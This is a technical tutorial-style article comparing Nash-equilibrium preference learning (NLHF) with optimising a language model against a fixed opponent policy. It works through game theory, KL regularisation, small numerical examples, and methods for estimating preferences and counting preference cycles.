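# Learning a Nash equilibrium from preferences, compared with optimising against a fixed policy

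## Preferences, policies and the game between them

Developers usually finish training a language model on comparisons. A person, or a model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response that judges pick. This process is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to what people want. Comparisons are easier to collect than absolute grades. Unlike a grade, however, a preference is always relative to another response, so someone has to decide what the model's responses should be preferred to before training it to produce preferred ones.

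One approach is to train the model to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent. The other is to look for a model that no opponent beats on average. Such a model is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to be preferred by the judge.

### The objects

Write x for a prompt and y and y′ for two responses to it. The preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y′. If seven readers in ten prefer summary A of an article to summary B, then P(A ≻ B) = 0.7. The definition carries one assumption, that P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. So P(B ≻ A) = 0.3, and any response scores one half against itself. That sounds like bookkeeping, but it does rule out a judge who favours whichever response comes first. (The prompt drops out of the notation from here on. With many prompts, everything below is an average over them.)

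A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each response. A language model is a policy, since it produces text by sampling. The win rate P(π ≻ π′) is the average preference for a response drawn from π over one drawn from π′. If one policy writes summary A 80% of the time and B the rest, and another always writes B, the first policy's win rate against the second is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Because the win rate is a weighted average, it is linear in each policy's probabilities, and most of the theory depends on this linearity.

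Training normally starts from a model that already writes decent text, the reference policy π_ref, and penalises the new policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal. If π_ref splits evenly between A and B, the divergence is about 0.19 for the 80/20 policy and about 0.69 for the policy that always writes A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for the penalty: a learned model of the judges may be more accurate near the responses it was trained on, and the developer may want to stay close to a policy known to be safe.

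The Bradley–Terry model adds a strong assumption about the judges. It gives every response y a single score r(y) and sets P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The odds therefore multiply, so if judges prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. Standard RLHF fits these scores to the comparisons and trains the policy to produce responses with higher scores.

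No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example of three people ranking three answers.

### Two objectives

The fixed-opponent objective takes some policy μ that does not change during training and asks for the π that maximises

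P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where the regularisation weight τ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it as a way to drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. In their set-up μ is the policy that generated the responses the judges compared, and π_ref is a separate object, though in practice the two are often the same model.

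Since μ stays put, P(y ≻ μ) is simply a number attached to each response, and it can do the job of a reward. The solution has a closed form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ μ) / τ ).

The formula takes each response's reference probability and gives it more weight the more often the response beats μ. As τ shrinks, the probability concentrates on the response that beats μ most often. Cycles among the other responses do not affect the result, because the formula uses only comparisons with μ's responses.

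Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, replacing each preference probability with its log-odds before averaging turns the objective for optimising against a fixed policy μ into the ordinary RLHF objective. The log-odds of y over y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), so averaging over the opponent's responses only subtracts a constant, and μ doesn't affect which policy is optimal. With the plain win rate, μ remains part of the problem and has to be chosen.

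The equilibrium objective has no μ to choose. It asks for the policy that solves

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For each candidate π, the inner minimum selects the opponent against which π does worst. The outer maximum then selects the candidate whose worst case is best.

### Why there is always a solution

This objective describes a two-player game, which we call the preference game. Each player chooses a policy and earns its win rate against the other player's policy. The game is symmetric because both players choose from the same policies under the same payoff rule. It is constant-sum because P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π) always add up to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

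No policy can guarantee more than one half in this game, since the opponent can copy it and P(π ≻ π) = 1/2. It is much less obvious that some policy guarantees one half, because if A, B and C form a cycle, any policy that always gives the same one of these responses loses to one of the other two.

The missing piece is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. It covers constant-sum games with finitely many options in which both players may randomise, and it states that the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference:

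max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) = min over π′, max over π of P(π ≻ π′).

We write v for the left-hand side. Since P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π), and subtracting from one swaps maxima and minima, the right-hand side equals 1 − max over π′, min over π of P(π′ ≻ π). This is 1 − v with the players' names swapped. The two sides are equal, so v = 1 − v, and the value of the game is one half.

So a policy exists that no opponent beats on average. When both players use it, neither can do better by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. It may have to be mixed, meaning that it spreads its probability over several responses. In an evenly balanced cycle of three, as in rock-paper-scissors, it gives each response a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a single response that beats every other one head to head, the equilibrium policy always chooses that response. Mixing is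 ordinary for a language model, which already samples its responses.

The theorem guarantees that the equilibrium policy has an average win rate of at least one half against any alternative, and often it is exactly one half. Every response that the policy itself uses has a win rate of exactly one half against it. Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a policy that "consistently produces responses preferred" over those of any alternative, which could suggest a stronger result. The policy has no weakness for an opponent to exploit, but it may not win by much against any particular opponent.

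The theorem also applies to policies whose probabilities can be chosen freely. A neural network sets its probabilities only indirectly, through its parameters, and the objective is not convex in those parameters. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that training is then not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium without further assumptions about the network.

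### The regularised game

Most work on language models keeps the KL penalty in the game as well, and charges it to both players:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref).

The two payoffs still add up to one, so the game is still symmetric and its value is still one half.

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. It makes a player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, so there is exactly one best response to any opponent (the policy that scores highest against that opponent). In a constant-sum game, any two equilibrium policies are best responses to each other as well as to themselves. Since each policy has only one best response, the two must be the same.

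Without the penalty, uniqueness can fail, and the equilibrium can also jump. Suppose there are only two responses. If 51% of judges prefer A, the equilibrium is always to give A. At 49% it is always to give B, and at exactly 50% every policy is an equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts this lack of smoothness with the regularised case, whose solution game theorists know as a quantal response equilibrium. The same paper writes that solution as a single equation. In the present notation it is

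π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ ).

This equation differs from the solution for a fixed opponent only in that π* replaces μ. One can evaluate the fixed-opponent formula directly, at least in a small example, but here the unknown policy appears on both sides. Most of the algorithmic work on the equilibrium is about getting around this circularity.

The regularisation that makes the equilibrium unique also weakens its guarantee, because π* is unbeatable only when both players' penalties are counted. Rearranging the definition shows that an opponent π′ can beat π* in plain win rate by up to τ × (KL(π′, π_ref) − KL(π*, π_ref)) above one half. An opponent that strays further from the reference than π* does may therefore win more than half of the comparisons, and a larger τ raises the limit on how many it can win.

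### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the amount by which the policy falls short of one half against its strongest opponent:

exploitability(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Suppose a policy always gives A, and the response that does best against A wins 80% of the time. The policy's worst-case win rate is 0.2, so its exploitability is 0.3. Exploitability is zero exactly at equilibrium and never exceeds one half. Tiapkin and colleagues define it for the regularised game by replacing P with P_τ. Some papers instead report a duality gap, which is the highest score any opponent gets against π minus the lowest score π gets against any opponent. When both players use the same policy, the gap is twice the exploitability.

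Since the win rate is linear in the opponent's policy, the strongest opponent in the unregularised game can always be one that gives a single response to each prompt. With three possible responses, only three need checking. A language model has far too many possible responses to check, and testing against a few opponents gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A high win rate against one fixed μ gives no upper bound, because a policy can beat μ 95% of the time and still lose every comparison to another policy.

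### Where the idea came from

Voting theorists described this equilibrium long before anyone trained a language model. In 1965 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed choosing among candidates by lottery, with probabilities set so that no other candidate would, in expectation, win a majority against the one drawn. Peter Fishburn's 1984 work made these "maximal lotteries" better known. The mathematics is the same when judges replace voters and responses replace candidates.

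Machine learning came to this idea through dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. A search engine faces roughly this problem when it shows users a blend of two rankings and records what they click on. Most earlier work had assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) saw good reasons to doubt this, particularly with a large set of policies. They proposed the "von Neumann winner" instead, a randomised choice that always exists and that beats or ties every other. They also let the best option depend on context, such as the user's query, which corresponds to the prompt.

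For language models, both objectives date from 2023 and come largely from the same people. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues posted the fixed-opponent objective in October. Munos and colleagues named the search for the equilibrium Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in a paper first circulated that year. All seven people who wrote the fixed-opponent paper also co-wrote the NLHF paper. The formulation does not depend on text, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) sets up the same regularised game for diffusion models, which underlie many image generators.

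### A warning about symbols

The papers share a small stock of Greek letters and assign them differently.

| Source | KL weight | Meaning of μ | Also note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation used here | τ | the fixed opponent | β is the mixture weight in Nash-MD, a training algorithm |
| Munos and colleagues | τ | the reference policy | β is the mixture weight |
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | τ | the policy that generated the compared responses | π_ref is separate from μ |
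| Tiapkin and colleagues | β | any competing policy | |
| *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* | β | the opponent | τ is a level of risk |
| Dudík and colleagues | none | not used | preferences run from −1 to +1, with 0 for an even match |

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) even uses τ for a response. These differences matter when comparing settings across papers. For Munos and colleagues, β = 1 means training against the fixed reference policy, whereas for Tiapkin and colleagues it would mean a KL penalty so heavy that the policy could barely leave the reference. Errors also need converting. An ε-approximate winner, as Dudík and colleagues define it, wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons, so its exploitability is at most ε/2.

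## Computing the two targets on small examples

With three responses, A, B and C, the two targets can differ and are still simple enough to compute by hand. The first examples leave out the KL penalty because the difference is easiest to see without it. A triple such as (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) lists a policy's probabilities for A, B and C.

### A cycle

Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. The table gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

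| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let the fixed opponent be μ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), a model that mostly writes B. Each response's win rate against μ is a weighted average of its row:

P(A ≻ μ) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.60

P(B ≻ μ) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50

P(C ≻ μ) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

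The best policy against this μ always gives A and wins 60% of comparisons. Mixing in B or C would lower that win rate. But C beats A in 60% of comparisons, so the policy has an exploitability of 0.1.

If the judges' preferences stay the same but the opponent now writes mostly C, with μ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the three win rates become 0.48, 0.58 and 0.48. The best policy against this opponent always gives B, even though B loses to A 30–70.

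The equilibrium needs no μ. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, note that in a cycle of three the equilibrium must use all three responses, whatever the exact percentages. Since every response in use ties with the equilibrium policy, there is one equation per response. For a policy (a, b, c), subtracting one half from each win rate leaves:

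A: 0.2b − 0.1c = 0

B: −0.2a + 0.2c = 0

C: 0.1a − 0.2b = 0

So a = c and c = 2b, and since the probabilities add up to one, the equilibrium is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A shortcut for cycles of three is that each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winner's preference probability minus one half. The margins are 0.2 for B against C, 0.1 for C against A and 0.2 for A against B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2. B gets the smallest share because A and C are the most evenly matched pair.

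Against the first μ, the equilibrium policy has a win rate of 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.50. Its win rate against the second μ is also 0.50, because A, B and C each score 0.50 against that μ. Since μ also scores 0.50 against itself, someone who measured progress by the win rate against μ would conclude that training had achieved nothing.

An equilibrium can beat, not just tie with, a response that it leaves out. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses lie on one cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero. It beats the fourth in five comparisons out of nine.

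A small change in the population of judges can also flip the best response to a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues describe three types of judge, each with a preference about only one pair of responses. The first type prefers B to A, the second A to C and the third C to B. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium gives every response a probability of one third. A slight change in the share of the first type shifts the equilibrium only slightly, but the best response to a uniform opponent becomes always choosing A if that share falls and always choosing B if it rises.

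### No cycle, and still a disagreement

Cycles are not necessary for the targets to differ. Suppose that A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and that B beats C with probability 0.95. The ranking is A, then B, then C, with no contradiction anywhere. A is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium always gives A. Against a uniform opponent, however, the win rates are:

P(A ≻ μ) = (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.55) / 3 ≈ 0.533

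P(B ≻ μ) = (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.633

P(C ≻ μ) = (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.50) / 3 ≈ 0.333

The best response is B, by ten points. A beats B in a narrow majority of judgements, but B beats C by a margin large enough to outweigh that loss.

Voting theorists know this way of scoring as the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define a response's Borda score as the probability that judges prefer it to a randomly drawn comparison response. If the comparison response comes from μ, the score is

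P(y ≻ μ) = Σ μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summed over all responses y′,

which is the number that the fixed-opponent objective attaches to each response. Without a penalty, then, the fixed-opponent target is the Borda winner, with μ supplying the weights. A Borda winner always exists, as Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) point out in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, whereas a Condorcet winner may not.

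The weights matter a great deal here. Compared with B, A does 0.05 better against A, 0.05 better against B and 0.40 worse against C. Its lead over B is therefore

P(A ≻ μ) − P(B ≻ μ) = 0.05 − 0.45 μ(C),

and B comes out ahead as soon as μ gives C more than one time in nine. So the choice between A and B depends on how often the opponent writes a response that loses to both of them.

That makes the target sensitive to near-duplicates, a problem that Halpern and colleagues consider natural for language models, which can word one answer in many ways. Suppose μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), so that A is narrowly the best response. If we add a second wording of C to the pool with the same weight as the first, C's share rises to about 0.18 and the best response switches to B. The equilibrium without a penalty is still A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) likewise points out that when AI agents are ranked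 by their results against each other, adding a redundant copy of an agent can change a uniform average but not an average weighted by the equilibrium.

In this example, the unpenalised equilibrium switches from A to B if P(A ≻ B) falls from 0.55 to 0.45, while B has the best average in both cases. Akash and colleagues list robustness to estimation errors as one of the Borda winner's advantages.

Standard RLHF behaves like the fixed-opponent objective in this respect. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores under the distribution the comparisons were drawn from, provided that data is unlimited and any score can be assigned to each response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) observes that RLHF therefore moves all its probability onto the Borda winner as the KL penalty weakens.

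In this example, with pairs drawn uniformly, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths (the exponentials of the scores) are about 2.43 for A, 3.79 for B and 1 for C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, but B actually wins only 45% of the time. The model still reproduces each response's average win rate exactly, which Munos and colleagues prove holds in general.

The example also works with ordinary judges. Liu and colleagues imagine five people ranking three responses. Two rank B first, then C, then A, and the other three rank A first, then B, then C. A beats each rival three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but B has the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8.

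### Preferences that fit a score

In the third example the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with strengths of 1 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C. A response's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so B beats A with probability 9/10, B beats C with probability 9/11, and C beats A with probability 2/3.

Without a penalty, the two targets are the same. B does better than A or C against each of the three, so it also does better against any mixture of them, and it is the Condorcet winner. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) state the general result in *Preference learning made easy* that under Bradley–Terry a single solution maximises the win rate against every possible opponent, while in general different opponents lead to different solutions.

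A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The top-ranked response then does at least as well as any other against each possible opponent, so the choice of μ cannot change which response is best (ties aside). The second example violates the condition, since B beats C 95% of the time but A beats C only 55% of the time.

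Restricting the available policies can make the two targets differ even when Bradley–Terry holds, and a KL penalty is a soft restriction of this kind. Munos and colleagues, who supplied these strengths, consider only policies that give A exactly twice as often as B. Among these, the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest average score, log(9)/3 ≈ 0.73, compared with log 2 ≈ 0.69 for always giving C. But always giving C wins 50 of every 99 comparisons with the mixture and is the equilibrium among the permitted policies. Against a fixed opponent that always gives B, the mixture does better, winning 23% of comparisons to C's 18%.

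### Putting the penalty back

Write s(y) for P(y ≻ μ). The fixed-opponent objective is then the average of s(y) under π, minus τ KL(π, π_ref). To see why the closed form given earlier maximises it, write that policy as

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp( s(y) / τ ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = τ log( π̂(y) / π_ref(y) ) + τ log Z. After substituting this into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and what remains is

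τ log Z − τ KL(π, π̂).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π̂. So π̂ is the unique best response, and any other policy scores lower by τ times its KL divergence from π̂.

In the regularised game the opponent's own penalty is a constant from the player's point of view, so the best response to μ is still π̂. Setting μ = π* then gives the equilibrium equation already stated:

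π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ ).

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, reach the same condition by taking a training loss built for a fixed opponent and letting the current policy generate the data. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) credits this quantal response equilibrium to the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, in whose model players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) derives the shortfall formula for the game as well, where any policy π earns exactly 1/2 − τ KL(π, π*) against the equilibrium π*.

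In the earlier cycle, with μ = π_ref = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and τ = 0.1, the win rates against μ were 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Dividing by τ gives 6, 5 and 4, so the exponential factors are in the ratio e² : e : 1, or about 7.39 : 2.72 : 1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 1.478, 1.631 and 0.200, and normalising gives a best response of about (0.45, 0.49, 0.06).

The equilibrium is harder to compute because the win rates depend on the policy we are solving for. One way is to guess a policy, compute the best response to it, and use that as the next guess. Starting from π_ref, the policies spiral slowly towards about (0.44, 0.40, 0.16), with A's probability going 0.20, 0.45, 0.56, 0.42, 0.34, 0.45 and so on. As a check, the win rates of A, B and C against this limiting policy are about 0.564, 0.444 and 0.464, and putting them into the formula returns the same policy. The procedure does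 not always converge. At τ = 0.01, it cycles from a policy that nearly always chooses A to one that nearly always chooses C, then to one that nearly always chooses B.

The weight τ controls how far apart the targets are:

| τ | Best response to μ | Regularised equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.22, 0.60, 0.18) | (0.22, 0.60, 0.18) |
| 0.1 | (0.45, 0.49, 0.06) | (0.44, 0.40, 0.16) |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.43, 0.20, 0.36) |
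| no penalty | (1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |

A heavy penalty keeps both policies so close to the reference policy that rounding hides the difference between them. As the penalty shrinks, each policy approaches its unpenalised version.

At τ = 0.1 the two policies perform similarly in this example. The best response wins 53.9% of comparisons with μ and the equilibrium wins 52.8%. The equilibrium beats the best response 50.1% of the time. They differ more in the worst case, where an opponent that always gives A beats the best response 59% of the time and the regularised equilibrium 56% of the time. The 56% can exceed one half because it leaves out the penalties.

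The two targets also differ in the Bradley–Terry example once the penalty is restored. One such case is μ = π_ref = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a model that nearly always writes the weakest response, with τ = 0.1 again.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against μ | 0.472 | 0.876 | 0.634 |
| Best response to μ | 0.225 | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Win rate against the equilibrium | 0.202 | 0.605 | 0.307 |
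| Equilibrium | 0.233 | 0.730 | 0.037 |

B's win rate is about 0.40 higher than A's against both μ and the equilibrium, so the relative probabilities of A and B hardly change. C's win rate is 0.16 higher than A's against μ but only 0.10 higher against the equilibrium, because C does well against A and poorly against B. C's probability falls by about two fifths.

Ordinary RLHF would give a third answer at the same τ. It multiplies each reference probability by the response's strength to the power 1/τ, here the tenth power, so B gets all but about three ten-millionths of the probability. The same τ restrains the two objectives very differently because win rates always lie between zero and one, while differences in log-odds have no upper limit.

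### Why two responses never disagree

With only A and B, the regularised targets are always identical. Let p = P(A ≻ B), and let the opponent give A with probability m. Then

P(A ≻ μ) − P(B ≻ μ) = [0.5m + p(1 − m)] − [(1 − p)m + 0.5(1 − m)] = p − 0.5.

The opponent's m has cancelled. The closed form depends on win rates only through their differences, so every opponent leads to the same policy, including the opponent that is the equilibrium itself:

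π(A) / π(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) exp( (p − 0.5) / τ ).

For p = 0.7, τ = 0.1 and an evenly split reference, both targets assign A a probability of 0.88, so an experiment with only two responses cannot distinguish the objectives.

The cancellation also works for more than two responses if A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C, because changing the opponent then shifts every win rate by the same amount. Three responses meet this condition when the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, counting a loss as negative. The sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 in the first example and 0.05 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.45 in the second, even though the second has no cycle. In the Bradley–Terry example it is about 0.08, which is why the penalised targets were close but not equal.

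Bradley–Terry preferences fail this test even though the model is built on differences between scores, because those differences are log-odds and the logistic function flattens them unevenly when it turns them into probabilities. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that splits log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a purely cyclic part. Under Bradley–Terry the cyclic part is zero, so when log-odds are the payoff, μ drops out (as noted earlier) and the penalised targets agree exactly.

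### When the targets agree

The two targets can coincide even when some responses form a cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth narrowly beats each of them. The fourth is both the equilibrium and the best response to a uniform opponent. The targets differ only for an unusual μ, such as one that always gives the first response. The third response beats the first 54% of the time and the fourth beats it 53% of the time, so the best response to this μ is the third.

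The two targets may often agree in practice. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) finds similar win rates on three datasets for choosing the response with the highest Borda score in a sample and for computing the equilibrium over that sample. In 73.8% of samples of 64 responses, the Borda winner beat every other candidate, so both methods returned the same response. This figure comes from one dataset, using a learned preference model, and applies to choosing from a sample without a penalty.

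Without a penalty, and setting exact ties aside:

- The targets agree for every μ if one response does at least as well as any other against each possible response. Bradley–Terry preferences guarantee this, and so does strong stochastic transitivity.
- If there is a Condorcet winner that does not meet that standard, agreement depends on μ. The targets agree when the Condorcet winner is also the μ-weighted Borda winner.
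- If there is no Condorcet winner, the targets differ. The equilibrium mixes several responses, while the best response to μ is a single one.

With a penalty, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability:

- The targets agree for every μ if margins add up, and only then. With two responses they always do.
- The targets also agree if μ happens to be the regularised equilibrium.
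- Bradley–Terry preferences are not enough for exact agreement when the payoff is the win rate, though they are when it is the log-odds.
- A large τ makes the targets nearly equal by holding both close to π_ref. As τ shrinks, the unpenalised conditions take over.

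## Getting a preference signal and testing it for cycles

All the preference probabilities were given in the worked examples. In practice, a developer has to estimate them, and one common method rules out cycles before training begins.

### Where the comparisons come from

People are the most direct source of preferences. Munos and colleagues point out that training needs no model of the judges if people can compare each new pair of responses as the policy writes it. A single verdict, recorded as 1 or 0, then replaces the probability that one response is preferred to the other. These verdicts match the probability on average, but each one is noisy, and training usually needs more comparisons than people can supply, so most developers use a model instead.

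A pairwise preference model reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Munos and colleagues built one by prompting a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries, converting one of its output values into a probability, and training it on human verdicts with a cross-entropy loss. The loss for each comparison is −log P(winner ≻ loser). If seven in ten judges prefer A to B and the model gives A probability p of being preferred, the average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the output approaches the share of judges who prefer A, which is the preference function.

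Developers can also ask an existing language model which response is better instead of training a preference model. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lists this "LLM-as-a-judge" method and the trained preference model as the two common ways to implement the preference function. A prompted judge is quick to set up, but its probabilities may not match the share of people who would agree with it.

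Finally, a developer can take a reward model, which scores each response separately, and turn its scores into preferences with the logistic function. As noted earlier, scores cannot reproduce a cycle, because the log-odds around any loop cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

whereas a cycle needs all three brackets to be positive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the converse as well: if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of a connected set of comparisons, some set of scores fits them exactly. Since both targets then pick the top-scoring response when there is no penalty, the equilibrium adds little beyond the small differences that a KL penalty introduces. Any cycle in the human data has already disappeared, and the fitted scores depend on which pairs the judges happened to see.

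In early work, Munos and colleagues trained a pairwise model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. Peak test accuracy was about 0.78 for the pairwise model and 0.76 for the reward model. This gap is weak evidence of cycles, because reading two responses side by side may help a model spot differences even when the preferences contain no cycles.

A practical drawback of pairwise models is that 64 responses make 2,016 pairs, each of which needs its own evaluation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with a model that reads each response once and represents it as a list of numbers. In the simplest version each response gets two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds of the first response over the second are

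a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the responses flips the sign, so the order of presentation cannot matter. If every b equals 1, the formula reduces to a difference of scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If A, B and C sit at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of about 0.87, or a probability of about 0.70. With enough numbers per response, the formula can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among a finite set of responses.

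This model was almost perfectly accurate on a test set that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than chance. The new model also beat the reward model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of separate pairs of better and worse responses. Neither result measures how often people's preferences are cyclic. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since built a training method on the same representation.

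### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

Cycles can also come from pooling people whose own rankings are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. A judge drawn at random from the three therefore prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. By symmetry, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third.

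Pásztor and colleagues let the three groups differ in size. If α₁ is the share of people who rank the responses A, B, C, α₂ the share who rank them B, C, A, and α₃ the share who rank them C, A, B, then

P(A ≻ B) = 1 − α₂, P(B ≻ C) = 1 − α₃ and P(C ≻ A) = 1 − α₁.

A cycle forms exactly when every group is smaller than one half. The margin rule for cycles of three then gives equilibrium probabilities of 1 − 2α₃ for A, 1 − 2α₁ for B and 1 − 2α₂ for C. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Mixing therefore gives every group's first choice some probability, but not in proportion to the group's size. The equilibrium chooses C more often than B, even though more people rank B first.

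Liu and colleagues prove that if people rank responses at random, the probability of a preference cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They prove the same for a model in which some responses tend to rank higher than others. Real judges may agree far more than these models assume, though, and a cycle among mediocre responses doesn't matter much if another response beats them all.

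Conflicting criteria can also produce cycles, just as disagreeing voters can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. The search covered every combination of three measures, so this is evidence that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that most triples are cyclic. A judge who weighs accuracy against brevity and tone could also have cyclic preferences.

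### Testing your own data

The test starts by sampling several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, preferably from the policy to be trained. Three responses per prompt is the minimum, and eight give 28 pairs and 56 triples. The judge then compares every pair, several times if its verdicts vary.

Averaging the results from both orders of each pair accounts for the effect of order on the judge. If the judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the matrix entry is 0.65. Trained pairwise models need this too, since Zhang and colleagues report that these models' outputs remain highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order during training.

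Order bias can be severe. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare three models' responses to each instruction in pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of the three verdicts for over 96% of instructions. Averaging both orders, rather than picking one at random, produced 17–44% fewer cycles with GPT-4-Turbo but slightly more with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged preferences were often near one half. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even where the order made no difference to any verdict.

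Next, count the cycles. Let s(y) be the number of other responses that y beats in more than half of judgements. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula for the number of cyclic triples among n responses:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(y)(s(y) − 1)/2, summed over all responses y.

The first term counts all triples, and the sum counts those without a cycle, because each of those contains exactly one response that beats the other two. Five responses with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins make ten triples, of which 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 have no cycle, so three are cyclic. If the judge compared only a random selection of pairs, the cycle rate among triples with all three comparisons is still an unbiased estimate of the rate among all triples.

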